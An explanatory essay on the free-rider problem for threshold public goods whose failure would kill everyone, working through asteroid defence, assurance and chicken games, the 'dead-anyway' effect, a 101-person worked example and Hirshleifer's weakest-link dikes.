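# Free-riding and contribution when a shared defence is all that prevents everyone's death

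## The free-rider problem and shared defence

The free-rider problem arises when people can enjoy a good whether or not they help pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. If enough people reason that way, nobody gets the good, even though everyone would have been better off paying for it. Clean air, street lighting and lighthouses are common examples, and national defence is perhaps the most common.

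In most of these cases a shortfall leaves people somewhat worse off, with a darker street or dirtier air. A defence against something that would kill everyone saves everyone if enough people fund it, but if too few do, everyone dies, including those who hoped to let others pay. Free-riding, which means enjoying a good that others paid for without contributing to it, then becomes a bet with one's own life. There is some truth both in the thought that no sensible person would take that bet and in the thought that one person's payment still changes nothing, whatever the stakes. The standard teaching example involves this kind of defence.

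### Asteroid defence as a public good

The economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok use an asteroid to explain the free-rider problem in *Public Goods and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a chapter of their introductory textbook. They compare spending $100 on jeans with spending it on asteroid deflection. Only people who pay for the jeans get them, but the $100 for asteroid deflection seems to buy nothing. Either enough other people pay and the asteroid misses the Earth without the extra $100, or too few pay and it hits anyway. A person is equally protected whether or not they pay, and if they keep the $100 they can have the jeans too. Cowen and Tabarrok conclude that most people will buy the jeans, and that this is why many firms sell jeans and none sells asteroid deflection.

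In Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009), Tabarrok explained that deflection benefits all of humanity, so the free-rider problem is worldwide. Neither markets nor governments supplied deflection at the time, so the example helps to correct the assumption, common among students, that a public good is whatever the government provides.

A public good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep non-payers from enjoying it, and non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not diminish anyone else's. Asteroid deflection is both, because nobody can make an asteroid miss only the people who paid, and protecting eight billion people costs no more than protecting one billion. Some goods have only one of the two properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* classifies fish in the open sea as non-excludable but rival, since a fish that one boat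 catches is gone for the others, and a film in a cinema as non-rival but excludable, since the cinema can turn people away.

National defence fits the definition a little less neatly. Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, divides it into deterrence and protection from attack. Deterrence is a pure public good because if an enemy decides not to attack a country, everyone in it benefits, and nobody's benefit comes at another's expense. Protection can be more uneven. Anti-aircraft guns around one town do little for the next, and a shelter has a limited number of places. Real asteroid defence is uneven in a similar way. The economist Scott Barrett told the Richmond Fed that medium-size asteroids pose a much bigger risk than the giant ones in films, because they are more common, and a medium-size asteroid would leave most of the world unharmed. A defence that saves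 either everybody or nobody is thus the extreme case in which both properties hold completely and nobody can buy protection privately.

### From Hume's meadow to Olson

The philosopher David Hume set out this reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought two neighbours could manage to drain a meadow they owned in common, because each could easily learn what the other intended and would see that if he failed to do his part, the result would be "the abandoning the whole project". He thought a thousand people could not do the same, because they would struggle to agree on a plan and carry it out, and each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. His remedy was government, which, he observed, builds bridges and harbours and also raises ramparts and equips fleets.

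Hume gives two explanations here, which later writers did not always distinguish. The first is that a thousand people have a harder time coordinating than two do. The second is that each of the two neighbours knows that the drainage depends on him, while a person in a crowd of a thousand does not know this about himself.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern theory its mathematical form in 1954, in an article of two and a half pages (Pickhardt, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, 2009). His definition covered only non-rivalry; Richard Musgrave added non-excludability in 1959. Samuelson wanted to know how much of a public good a society ought to have, which depends on how much each person values it. A good that comes in a single unit is worth providing if the total everyone would be willing to pay exceeds the cost. That total is hard to find out,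 because each person has a selfish interest in sending what Samuelson called "false signals" (quoted in Economic Sociology & Political Economy, *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017) and pretending to want the good less than they do. This is probably harder to pretend when the good is survival, but people can still claim that they cannot afford to pay or that they do not believe the threat is real.

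In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) turned the problem into a general theory of groups, challenging the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not contribute to a shared goal, even if they all agree on it and on how to reach it, unless their group is quite small or something such as coercion or a private reward pushes them to. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson applied it to labour unions and lobbies, and to defence and policing, which states pay for with taxes because voluntary payments would not cover them.

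Olson also considered the common objection that a rational person will contribute because she knows that if she does not, others will not either, and the whole effort will fail. He replied that in a large organisation nobody notices the loss of one member's dues. The loss hardly changes the burden on each of the others, so they have no reason to stop paying, and she has no reason to expect them to.

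This reply is right that one person's secret decision to keep her $100 does not cause millions of strangers to keep theirs. But it concerns only her influence on other people. It doesn't address what happens if the others have paid almost enough and the total is short by exactly her share.

### Thresholds and three kinds of game

That possibility matters because many defences give no protection unless they are complete, just as half a rocket can't deflect anything. A group gets a threshold public good only if contributions reach a set level. A contribution is decisive if the total would have fallen short without it. Each of Hume's neighbours makes a decisive contribution, provided that the other does his part.

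A small example shows how much the incentive to free-ride depends on whether contributions are decisive. Suppose Bob and Sally are considering building a flood wall worth 100 to each of them. The first row of the table uses numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods, whose example is a radio station. Each of the other two rows changes one feature. The figures are Bob's gains and losses, and Sally's are the same with the roles reversed.

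| The situation | Both pay | Only Bob pays | Only Sally pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: the wall costs 150, and anyone who pays alone covers the whole bill | 25 | −50 | 100 | 0 |
| Assurance game: the wall costs 150, and each person can pay only 75, with no refund | 25 | −75 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken: the wall costs 80, and anyone who pays alone covers the whole bill | 60 | 20 | 100 | 0 |

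To see what will happen in each row, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. (What follows leaves aside equilibria in which people choose at random.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob does better by not paying, whether or not Sally pays. If she pays, he gets 100 by not paying and 25 by paying. If she doesn't, he gets 0 by not paying and loses 50 by paying. Sally faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for neither to pay. Each then gets 0, when both could have had 25 by paying. People usually have this structure in mind when they talk about free-riding.

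In the assurance game, the wall costs the same and is worth the same, but neither person can build it alone. Bob now does best by paying if Sally pays, since 25 is better than 0, and by withholding if she withholds. There are two equilibria, one where both pay and one where neither does, and both people prefer the first. Bob gains nothing by letting Sally pay alone, because then there is no wall. He will pay if he is confident enough that she will.

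Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this game, the wall is cheap enough that one person would gain from building it alone, so Bob should pay only if Sally does not. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one of them pays. Each wants the other to pay, and the danger is that both hold out too long.

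The wall is the same in the first and second rows, but Bob's incentive changes. The prisoner's dilemma depends on the assumption that Sally will cover the entire 150 if Bob backs out, at a loss to herself of 50. If she will, the wall gets built whether or not Bob contributes, and his payment only reduces hers. If each person can give no more than a fixed share, Sally's payment is not enough without Bob's, so he no longer has a reason to free-ride.

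The table also separates two motives that are often confused. Anomaly (2015) distinguishes people who want to ride on the efforts of others from people who see the free riders and decline to contribute because they doubt that enough others will. The first motive is greed for a good that others will fund anyway, and the second is fear that a payment will be wasted. Bob has both motives in the prisoner's dilemma, only fear in the assurance game, and only greed in chicken.

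Scholars disagree about which of these games count as free-rider problems. Russell Hardin's earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* identified the logic of collective action with a prisoner's dilemma among many people. The current version argues that this is too narrow. In its example, a person may have an incentive not to pay for the police when millions of other taxpayers fund them, but might gladly join a local patrol if there were no police at all. Because withholding is not the best choice in every circumstance, the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, but it is still a free-rider problem. The current version nevertheless excludes the game of chicken. That seems too strict for a shared defence, where someone who holds back because another person will contribute is free-riding in the ordinary sense.

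Taylor argues that assurance games, and especially chicken, describe important classes of public goods better than the prisoner's dilemma, and that some cooperation is arguably more likely in them even if people meet only once. If Taylor is right, observers who treat every shared defence as a prisoner's dilemma will be too pessimistic about some of them. They will also look for the wrong remedy, since knowing that Sally will pay is enough to make Bob pay in the assurance game but gives him a reason to keep his money in chicken.

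### The case that the asteroid argument leaves out

Suppose that deflecting an asteroid costs $1 billion, and that the only way to raise the money is to ask people for $100 each. The threshold is then ten million contributors. From the point of view of any one person, there are three possibilities:

- Fewer than 9,999,999 other people pay. The mission fails, and another $100 would not have saved it.
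- Ten million or more other people pay. The mission goes ahead, and another $100 adds nothing.
- Exactly 9,999,999 other people pay. The mission goes ahead if this person pays and fails if she does not.

Cowen and Tabarrok's argument considers only the first two possibilities and concludes that the $100 makes no difference. In the third, the $100 decides the outcome. They partly acknowledge this in the video version, Marginal Revolution University's *Public Goods*, where the narrator says that a payment is "probably not going to make a difference" but then says that there are really only two cases to consider. That step is the weak point, because an unlikely case is still possible, and an argument that withholding is better whatever happens has to cover every possible case.

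Let *p* be the probability that exactly 9,999,999 others pay, *B* what the good is worth to the person deciding, and *c* the contribution. With the third case restored, paying costs *c* for certain and brings *B* with probability *p*, so a self-interested person who weighs outcomes by their probability should pay if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*.

The omission does no harm when the good is worth less to a person than her contribution. Someone who would get $20 of pleasure from a fireworks display should not give $100 towards it, even if she knows that her money will decide whether it happens. If the good is worth $1,000 to her, she should give $100 only if the chance that her payment is decisive is more than one in ten. In a group of millions that chance will normally be far smaller, so the two-case argument works well enough for most public goods. If the good is worth $1 million to her,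 however, any chance above one in ten thousand is enough. The required chance keeps falling as the good becomes more valuable, and at some point it is no longer obvious that she can safely ignore the chance of being decisive.

None of this proves that people should pay for the asteroid mission. The chance of being decisive may fall even faster than the stakes rise, particularly in a very large group. But the textbook argument leaves out the case in which a person keeps her $100 and dies along with everyone else as a result. How much weight she should give that case depends on the size of the chance and the stakes, which can't be settled by counting cases.

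## How certain death changes the value of contributing

The rule that a self-interested person should pay if *p* × *B* is greater than *c* treats her contribution as a loss whatever happens. That is right for a fireworks display. If too few people give and the organisers have already spent the money, she has no fireworks and is $100 poorer. But if an asteroid mission fails for lack of funds, she dies whether or not she gave $100, so giving it leaves her no worse off.

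In the assurance game over Bob and Sally's flood wall, Bob's only reason to hold back was that he would lose 75 if he paid and Sally did not. Now suppose that the flood will kill them both unless the wall goes up, and that living on with his money is worth 100 to Bob. If he pays and Sally does not, he ends up with 0 instead of −75, the same as if he keeps his money and drowns. Paying can no longer leave him worse off, and it saves his life if Sally pays too.

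In the game of chicken, where either Bob or Sally could build the wall alone, none of Bob's payoffs change. Certain death removes the fear of a wasted payment but not greed, because the best outcome for Bob is still to live behind a wall that Sally paid for.

### The condition for contributing

The same reasoning works for a group of any size. The condition for contributing under certain death rests on three assumptions. First, everyone lives if enough people contribute, and otherwise everyone dies. Second, death comes before anyone can enjoy the money they kept. Third, each person cares only about her own life and money.

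Let *V* be the value to a person of surviving with her wealth intact, in the same units as the contribution *c*. Let *q* be the chance that enough other people contribute without her, and let π be the chance that her contribution is decisive. Otherwise, the group fails even if she contributes. The table gives her payoffs, first for an ordinary threshold good also worth *V*, and then for a defence without which everyone dies.

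| What the others do | Probability | Ordinary good: she pays | Ordinary good: she withholds | Certain death: she pays | Certain death: she withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough contribute without her | *q* | *V* − *c* | *V* | *V* − *c* | *V* |
| They are one contribution short | π | *V* − *c* | 0 | *V* − *c* | 0 |
| They are further short | 1 − *q* − π | −*c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary good, she can expect (*q* + π)*V* − *c* if she pays and *qV* if she withholds. Paying is at least as good if

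π*V* ≥ *c*.

This is the earlier rule in new letters. Under certain death, she can expect (*q* + π)(*V* − *c*) if she pays and still *qV* if she withholds. Subtracting *qV* from both leaves the condition

π*V* ≥ (*q* + π)*c*.

The benefit of paying, on the left, is the same in both inequalities. The cost, on the right, is lower under certain death because her contribution is a loss to her only if she survives. The condition can also be written as π/(*q* + π) ≥ *c*/*V*. The left side is now the probability that, if she pays and survives, she survived because of her payment. She should pay if that probability is at least *c*/*V*.

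Economists who study medical spending call this discount the "dead-anyway" effect, a name from Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996). They point out that someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost all his wealth on a small chance of a cure, since he will probably have no other use for the money. In Porat and Tabbach's example in *Risk of Death* (2010), a man with $4 million and no family has a 40% chance of surviving an illness, which a $500,000 operation would raise to 50%. He values life itself at $1 million and the enjoyment of his wealth at $4 million, so *V* is $5 million.

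No other contributors are involved here, but the condition still applies if *q* is his chance of surviving without the operation and π is what the operation adds to it. The benefit, π*V*, is $500,000, which only just matches the price under the ordinary rule. But he has a 50% chance of dying even after the operation, so the certain-death condition counts only half the price, $250,000, and the operation is well worth having. Under the same condition, the most he should pay is $1 million, the figure Porat and Tabbach reach.

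Porat and Tabbach regard this as overspending. The man counts the $500,000 as a loss only if he survives, but other people could have used it if he died, so the cost to society is the full amount. This objection does not apply to a defence that saves everyone or no one. If the defence fails, nobody is left to use the money, so it is worthless to society as well as to the person who kept it.

People may not actually reason this way. Pratt and Zeckhauser discuss a version of Russian roulette in which a player can pay to have one bullet removed from a six-chamber gun. By the certain-death condition, he should pay up to a sixth of *V* to go from one bullet to none. He should pay up to a third of *V* to go from four to three, because he would still have an even chance of dying. Yet according to psychological research they cite, people value going from four to three less. They seem to place extra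 value on complete safety. People with that attitude might be reluctant to pay for a defence that will probably fail, even when they have no other use for the money.

### The same incentives as a money-back guarantee

A money-back guarantee returns contributions if the threshold is missed. With a guarantee, a contributor to a failed ordinary project ends up with 0 instead of −*c*. That payoff is the only entry in the table that differs between the ordinary good and certain death, so the guarantee produces the same condition as certain death, π*V* ≥ (*q* + π)*c*.

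Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, state this condition for refunds. They set the value of the good to 1. A person is then indifferent between paying and not paying when π equals *c* times *q* + π, where *q* + π is the chance that the required number of contributions is reached if that person pays. The paper is not about lethal threats, but its results for refunds apply to them if the three assumptions hold.

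A refund leaves the members of a failed group alive with their money, while certain death leaves them with nothing. In both cases, however, someone who contributed to a failed effort is no worse off than someone who did not.

Certain death, like a guarantee, gives people no reason to pay for something they expect to succeed without them. A guarantee only protects them from losing money if the project fails. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) argued in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* that a guarantee can undermine itself, because people who expect it to make the project succeed can safely keep their money. In their experiments, it worked no better than having no guarantee. A lethal threat could undermine itself in the same way. If everyone thinks that nobody would be foolish enough to let the defence fail, everyone has a reason to leave it to the others.

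### An example with 101 people

Suppose Sally belongs to a group of 101 people facing a lethal threat. The defence needs 51 contributors at $1,000 each, and Sally values her survival at $10 million, so *c*/*V* is 1 in 10,000. She thinks each of the 100 others will contribute with probability *x*, independently of the rest.

Her contribution is decisive if exactly 50 of the 100 others contribute. The chance of this is the number of ways to choose 50 out of 100, multiplied by *x*⁵⁰(1 − *x*)⁵⁰. *q* is the sum of the corresponding chances for 51 to 100 contributors. The table shows the results for three values of *x*.

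| Chance that each other person gives (*x*) | π | *q* | π*V* | Cost in the ordinary game (*c*) | Cost under certain death ((*q* + π)*c*) | Ordinary game | Certain death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000013 | 0.000009 | $130 | $1,000 | $0.02 | Withhold | Contribute |
| 0.5 | 0.0796 | 0.4602 | about $796,000 | $1,000 | $540 | Contribute | Contribute |
| 0.7 | 0.000013 | 0.999978 | $130 | $1,000 | $999.99 | Withhold | Withhold |

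At 0.5, Sally has about an 8% chance of deciding the outcome. That chance is worth so much to her that it hardly matters how she values what she would give up by contributing.

At 0.3, she expects about 30 of the others to contribute, far fewer than the 50 she would need, so she will almost certainly die whatever she does. Paying raises her chance of survival from about 1 in 111,000 to about 1 in 45,000. For an ordinary good, this improvement is worth $130, so she shouldn't pay $1,000 for it. When failure means certain death, however, she is so unlikely to live to spend the $1,000 that its expected value to her is two cents, and she should pay.

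At 0.7, she is exactly as likely to be decisive as at 0.3, but if she is not decisive, the others have almost certainly already saved her. Because she will almost certainly survive even if she keeps her $1,000, the prospect of death does not make her pay. She would pay only if she valued her survival at about $77 million or more.

These results do not depend much on the figure of $10 million. If *V* were $1 million, all six decisions would be the same.

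In the ordinary game, Sally should contribute if *x* is between about 0.32 and 0.68. Under certain death, the upper limit is almost the same, but there is no lower limit. If everyone in the ordinary game gives with a probability below 0.32, each person has a reason to give less often, and contributions collapse. Under certain death, each has a reason to give more often until the probability reaches 0.68. Everyone is then indifferent between contributing and not contributing, so choosing at random with that probability is a Nash equilibrium. Nöldeke and Peña likewise find only one such equilibrium in their analysis of refunds, apart from the one in which nobody gives.

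In that equilibrium the defence fails about once in 8,700 times. By Sally's own valuation, her share of the payments and the remaining risk of death together cost her about $1,800. If all 101 people paid, half the money would be unnecessary, but each person would lose only $1,000 and so be better off. Greed leaves the group with a smaller margin of safety than its members would choose if they could make a binding agreement.

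### Why "nobody contributes" is a fragile equilibrium

If nobody else contributes, Sally cannot save the group on her own, so she gains nothing by contributing. The same is true of everyone else. So it is a Nash equilibrium for nobody to contribute, even when this means certain death for everyone.

The reason it is an equilibrium changes, though. In the ordinary game, Sally would lose $1,000 by paying alone, so she has a reason to withhold. When failure means certain death, she gets nothing whether or not she pays alone, so she is indifferent. Even the smallest chance that the others will contribute is then enough to give her a reason to pay. If each of them contributes with a probability of 1%, the chance that exactly 50 will contribute is about one in 10⁷¹, and the chance that more than 50 will is about a hundred times smaller. So if Sally pays and survives, there is a 99% chance that her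 payment was needed, and by the condition above she should pay.

Game theorists can test for this kind of fragility using trembling-hand perfection, an idea proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten. *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Mean Field Games* (2026) defines it as robustness to arbitrarily small mistakes. An equilibrium passes if its choices remain best under some pattern of rare mistakes by the players. *Analysis of trembling hand perfect equilibria in quantum games* (2007) gives an example with two players and two equilibria, one of which fails because if either player might deviate from it even very rarely, the other does better by deviating too. Bob and Sally's lethal version of the assurance game has the same structure. It is an equilibrium for both to withhold and drown, but if there is any chance that Sally will contribute by mistake, Bob should contribute.

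For the larger group, the argument depends on the others making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that Sally sees only two possibilities, that nobody else pays or that a government pays the whole bill. Then *q* is positive but π is zero, so she should withhold. A small hope of rescue gives her a reason to contribute only if it includes some chance that everyone else's payments will fall exactly one contribution short.

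The group can also get stuck at numbers of contributors other than zero. If 30 people pay when the defence needs 51, none of the other 71 can save the group by joining alone, and none of the 30 gains by taking the money back, since they will die anyway. The same is true for any number up to 49. In the ordinary game, each of the 30 would rather keep the $1,000, so this is not an equilibrium. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, found the corresponding pattern for refunds. If players do not choose at random, every equilibrium without a refund is also an equilibrium with one, and a refund can add others. They also found that it is an equilibrium under both rules for exactly the required number of people to contribute.

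All this depends on death being certain, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper studies a collective-risk game, in which players who miss a joint target lose their remaining money with a known probability. Six AI language models had 40 units each and together needed to put 120 into a pool. The paper's mathematical analysis finds only two kinds of equilibrium for any risk of loss below one. Either nobody contributes, or the players hit the target exactly and none gives more than the risk multiplied by 40. A group that gives something but misses the target is not in equilibrium, because any contributor would do better to keep the money and hope to escape the loss.

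If the loss is certain, this last step fails, and Huynh and colleagues note that many outcomes that miss the target then become weak equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing their contribution but some would lose nothing by it. Suppose all six players contribute 10, so the pool holds 60 and no single player has enough left to make up the difference. At a risk of 100%, none of them has any reason to take the 10 back. At 99%, taking it back gives a player a one-in-a-hundred chance of keeping those 10 units, which is worth only a tenth of a unit. Zero contribution is a stable equilibrium at any risk below 100%, but when the risk is very close to 100%, a player expects to lose very little by contributing.

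### When fear returns

The fragility of zero contribution depends on money kept in a failed group being worth nothing. Even the value of a cup of coffee on the last morning would outweigh one chance in 10⁷¹ of being decisive. The condition therefore has to allow for the possibility that kept money is worth something.

Let φ be the value of a dollar kept in a failed group as a share of its value to a survivor, and let *r* be the chance that the group fails even if Sally pays. As long as *V* is much larger than anything she could enjoy before the end, she should contribute if

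π*V* ≥ (*q* + π + φ*r*)*c*.

This is the certain-death condition if φ is 0 and, because *q*, π and *r* add up to 1, the ordinary one if φ is 1. In the example, when each of the others gives with a probability of 0.3, Sally should contribute only if φ is below about 0.13. If she can get more than $130 worth of enjoyment out of her $1,000 before she dies, she should keep it. When the others give with a probability of 0.2, a small fraction of a cent's worth of enjoyment is enough to make keeping it the better choice. So with any realistic value of φ, fear returns among people who expect few others to contribute, the same people for whom certain death was supposed to have removed it.

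The American radio host Harold Camping predicted that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011, and that those left behind would suffer for five months before God destroyed the world. In a field experiment in the weeks before that date, reported in *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and larger amounts four weeks later, after the predicted date. Nearly all preferred the $5 to any later amount up to $500. Members of a Seventh-day Adventist church, who expected nothing special on that date, made choices in line with ordinary impatience.

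The followers behaved as if money would be worthless after the end, as the certain-death condition assumes. But they also took the $5, and Augenblick and colleagues mention media reports of believers who were drawing down their bank accounts and closing their businesses. Some participants told the researchers of similar plans. People who expect the world to end soon may still have uses for money in the meantime, and whatever they spend cannot go towards a defence.

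φ therefore depends on how much warning people get. If a threat is a few hours away, money can buy little before it arrives, and φ may be close to 0. If astronomers discover an asteroid 30 years before it is due to hit, people can spend their money over those years much as they would have done anyway, so φ is close to 1 and nearly all of the fear remains. An early warning gives engineers more time to build a defence, but it also gives people a better reason not to pay for one they expect to fail.

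Surviving heirs have a similar effect. If Sally's children live somewhere the threat will not reach, the $1,000 is worth something to her even if she dies. It could be worth more than if she lived. Pratt and Zeckhauser observe that this can happen when a family depends on one person's earnings, which is a reason to buy life insurance. In that case φ is greater than 1, and a wasted contribution is a greater loss to Sally than it would be with an ordinary good.

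People without heirs could in principle sell their estates in advance. Porat and Tabbach propose a contract they call "reverse insurance", in which a company inherits a person's wealth if she dies and pays her a sum if she lives. This would give Sally a reason to care about money she leaves behind. But the company must still exist after her death to collect. If the threat would kill everyone, no company could offer this contract, and no heir could inherit.

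If the threat would probably but not certainly kill everyone, some fear returns even when there is no time to spend anything. Suppose that a failed defence leads to death with probability *d*, and that if Sally is lucky she lives on with whatever money she has left. Then she should contribute if

π*dV* ≥ (1 − *rd*)*c*.

The expression in brackets is her chance of surviving if she pays, which is also her chance of being alive to miss the money. In the example where *x* is 0.3, if *d* is 90%, the benefit is $117 and the cost is $100, so she should still contribute. If *d* is 80%, the benefit falls to $104 but the cost rises to $200, so she should withhold. The benefit and cost are equal when *d* is about 88%. Even when a threat is very likely to kill her, she can have much the same incentive to free-ride as someone deciding whether to pay for fireworks.

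The same calculation applies if the threat would kill most people but spare a random few. But people who know they would survive, because they own a shelter or live far away, have the ordinary reasons to fear a wasted payment and also less to gain from the defence. Most potential contributors are probably in this position when the threat is one of the medium-size asteroids that concern Barrett.

### Is survival infinitely valuable?

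One might object to putting a price on Sally's life, since no amount of money would persuade most people to accept certain death. Perhaps *V* should therefore be infinite. Then π*V* is also infinite whenever π is above zero, and Sally should contribute however small her chance of being decisive. She should pay at 0.7 as well as at 0.3, even if she could enjoy her money before she dies. Neither greed nor fear would give anyone a reason to free-ride, unless their own contribution could not possibly matter.

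But the same argument applies to everything else that affects her safety. It implies that she should spend her last dollar on any precaution that reduces her risk of death by one in a trillion, and never buy anything that doesn't make her safer, such as jeans. It also implies that she can't say which of two precautions is better, since both are infinitely valuable.

People do not act as if their lives were infinitely valuable, and economists have used their choices to estimate a finite value. If employers have to pay lumberjacks an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them, then 1,000 people would together give up $1 million to avoid one expected death, and economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post, quotes this example and rejects it, drawing on the work of the economist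 Peter Dorman to argue that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for more dangerous jobs. If so, the $1 million figure is unreliable, but people who do dangerous work for no extra pay are even further from treating their lives as infinitely valuable.

No sum would compensate most people for certain death. In *Trying to value a life*, Broome objects to economists valuing deadly projects by adding up the finite sums that people would accept for a small extra risk of death. The same method gives an infinite cost if everyone knows in advance who will die, and Broome argues that economists cannot legitimately avoid this result by valuing the risk of death instead of death itself.

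This may well be right as a criticism of how governments value other people's lives, but a person can refuse any sum for certain death and still place a finite value on her own survival. Suppose that Sally values her survival at $10 million, has no heirs, and would be paid before facing a risk but could not spend the money until afterwards. She would want about $10,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. For an even chance of death she would want $10 million, because she would have only an even chance of living to use the money. For a 99% chance she would want $990 million. No amount would be enough for certain death, because money is no use to her when she is dead, which is also what removed the fear of a wasted contribution. Her refusal does not imply that she should give $1,000 for any chance of survival, however small.

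Sally also does not need to place an infinite value on the defence to have reason to contribute when she expects most others to do so. The calculation has assumed that she does not care whether the other 100 people survive. If she values each of their lives at 7% of her own, the defence is worth $80 million to her, which is more than the $77 million needed to make paying worthwhile when each of the others contributes with a probability of 0.7.

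## Whether the defence needs everyone, some people or only one

The defence in Sally's example needed 51 contributors out of 101, so up to 50 people could keep their money and still live. Nobody could have free-ridden if it had needed all 101, while up to 100 people could have if it had needed only one.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods along these lines in 1983. His main example is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so a high dike is useless if a neighbour's is low. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule, in which everyone's protection equals the smallest individual effort. Under the summation rule, protection equals the total of all efforts, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest single effort.

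Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort, or on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters. Many defences combine these rules. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) describes a family of cases between summation and weakest-link, in which every effort counts for something but the smallest efforts count most.

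If each person contributes either *c* or nothing, the rules differ only in how many contributors the defence needs. The table applies the certain-death condition, π*V* ≥ (*q* + π)*c*, to each case. Here π is the chance that a person's contribution is decisive, and *q* is the chance that enough others contribute for the defence to succeed without hers.

| Contributors needed | *q* | She should contribute under certain death if | Reasons to withhold from an ordinary good | Reasons to withhold under certain death |
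|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | *V* ≥ *c* (if π is above 0) | Fear | None |
| Some | Between 0 and 1 − π | π*V* ≥ (*q* + π)*c* | Fear and greed | Greed |
| One | 1 − π | π*V* ≥ *c* | Greed | Greed |

### If the defence needs everyone

When the defence needs every member of the group, the others cannot save Sally unless she contributes. Greed gives her no reason to withhold her contribution, because she would not live to enjoy what she kept. Nor does the fear of wasting it, because if the defence fails she dies whether or not she contributed.

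With an ordinary good, people may still hold back for fear that others won't pay. Suppose that a good is provided only if all 101 people pay $1,000 each, and that it is worth $10 million to Sally. She should pay only if there is at least a one in 10,000 chance that all the others will, which requires each of them to be at least 91.2% likely to pay. If everyone will certainly die without the good, she should pay even if the others are less likely than that to pay, as long as she can't enjoy the money before she dies.

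Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a two-person example by Jack and David Hirshleifer. The example is an assurance game, like the one over Bob and Sally's flood wall. It also has an equilibrium in which each person contributes with a probability of one half. That equilibrium disappears if failure would kill them both, because any chance that the other will contribute is then enough reason to contribute.

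If the defence needs everyone, each person has an excellent reason to contribute, but a single hold-out will kill them all. If 1,000 people each independently have a 99.9% chance of contributing, there is only a 37% chance that they all will. Someone may be ill, unable to afford it, or unconvinced that the threat is real. For the group to have a 99% chance of survival, each member would have to be about 99.999% reliable.

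One remedy is to allow a margin for such failures. If the defence needs only 990 of the 1,000 people, and each is still 99.9% certain to pay, the chance of failure falls to about one in 100 million. But the margin also weakens each person's incentive to pay. Sally's payment is now decisive only if exactly ten of the other 999 people fail to pay, which has a chance of about one in ten million. If she values her survival at $10 million, that chance is worth about $1 to her, so she should free-ride and keep her $1,000. Everyone else can reason the same way, and people who did so would not stay 99.9% certain to pay.

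On Anarchia, the owners also choose how high to build. Each has a height he would prefer if everyone else matched it, and nobody gains by building higher than the lowest dike. Any common height from zero up to the lowest of these preferred heights is therefore an equilibrium, as Cornes and Hartley (2007) show in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*. The upper limit depends on the owner with the least to gain relative to his costs. If costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds building very expensive, so Varian concludes that a weakest-link defence becomes less reliable as the group grows.

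Hirshleifer expected the owners to settle on the highest of these equilibria, because they all prefer it. Varian adds that it is the only equilibrium if they build one after another and each can see what the previous owners have built. The first owner can safely build to that height, since he knows the next will match him. But according to Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, even the best equilibrium is inefficient if people know only their own costs.

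Experiments do not support Hirshleifer's optimism. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post that retells the story with four landowners, reports that people usually end up at a worse equilibrium. Each expects someone else to leave a low dike and sees no point in building a higher one. However, the effort a player saves in such an experiment is worth just as much if the group fails, while someone who would drown behind the low dike has no such reason to save effort. The experiments are probably a good guide to what people do when a flood would ruin their land, but they probably understate the effort people would make if it would certainly kill them.

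### Disasters and the trouble with the island

Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why people often behave with extraordinary unselfishness in disasters. He argued that a community's survival may then depend on every person doing his duty, which removes the usual temptation to leave the work to others. If a lifeboat will sink unless everyone aboard keeps bailing, a passenger who stops will drown with the others, so even one who cares only about himself has a reason to continue.

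This explanation fits a lifeboat better than a city. After an earthquake, thousands of people may dig for survivors, and the rescue does not depend on any one of them. Many are no longer in danger, and the people they dig out may be strangers. Neither fear for their own lives nor any of the three rules explains why they help. Hirshleifer may be right about small groups in immediate danger, but much of what people do in disasters probably comes from sympathy or a sense of duty.

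Brooks objects that even Anarchia does not fit the weakest-link rule, because an owner can build a dike around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbour. Brooks imagines a square island divided between a western and an eastern owner. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square. If the western owner also builds along the boundary, he needs three sides' worth of dike but stays dry whatever his neighbour does. The eastern owner can then use the boundary wall for free and needs only two sides' worth. Acting separately, they build five sides' worth, while a joint dike around the island would take four, so cooperation saves them money but is not needed to keep them both dry.

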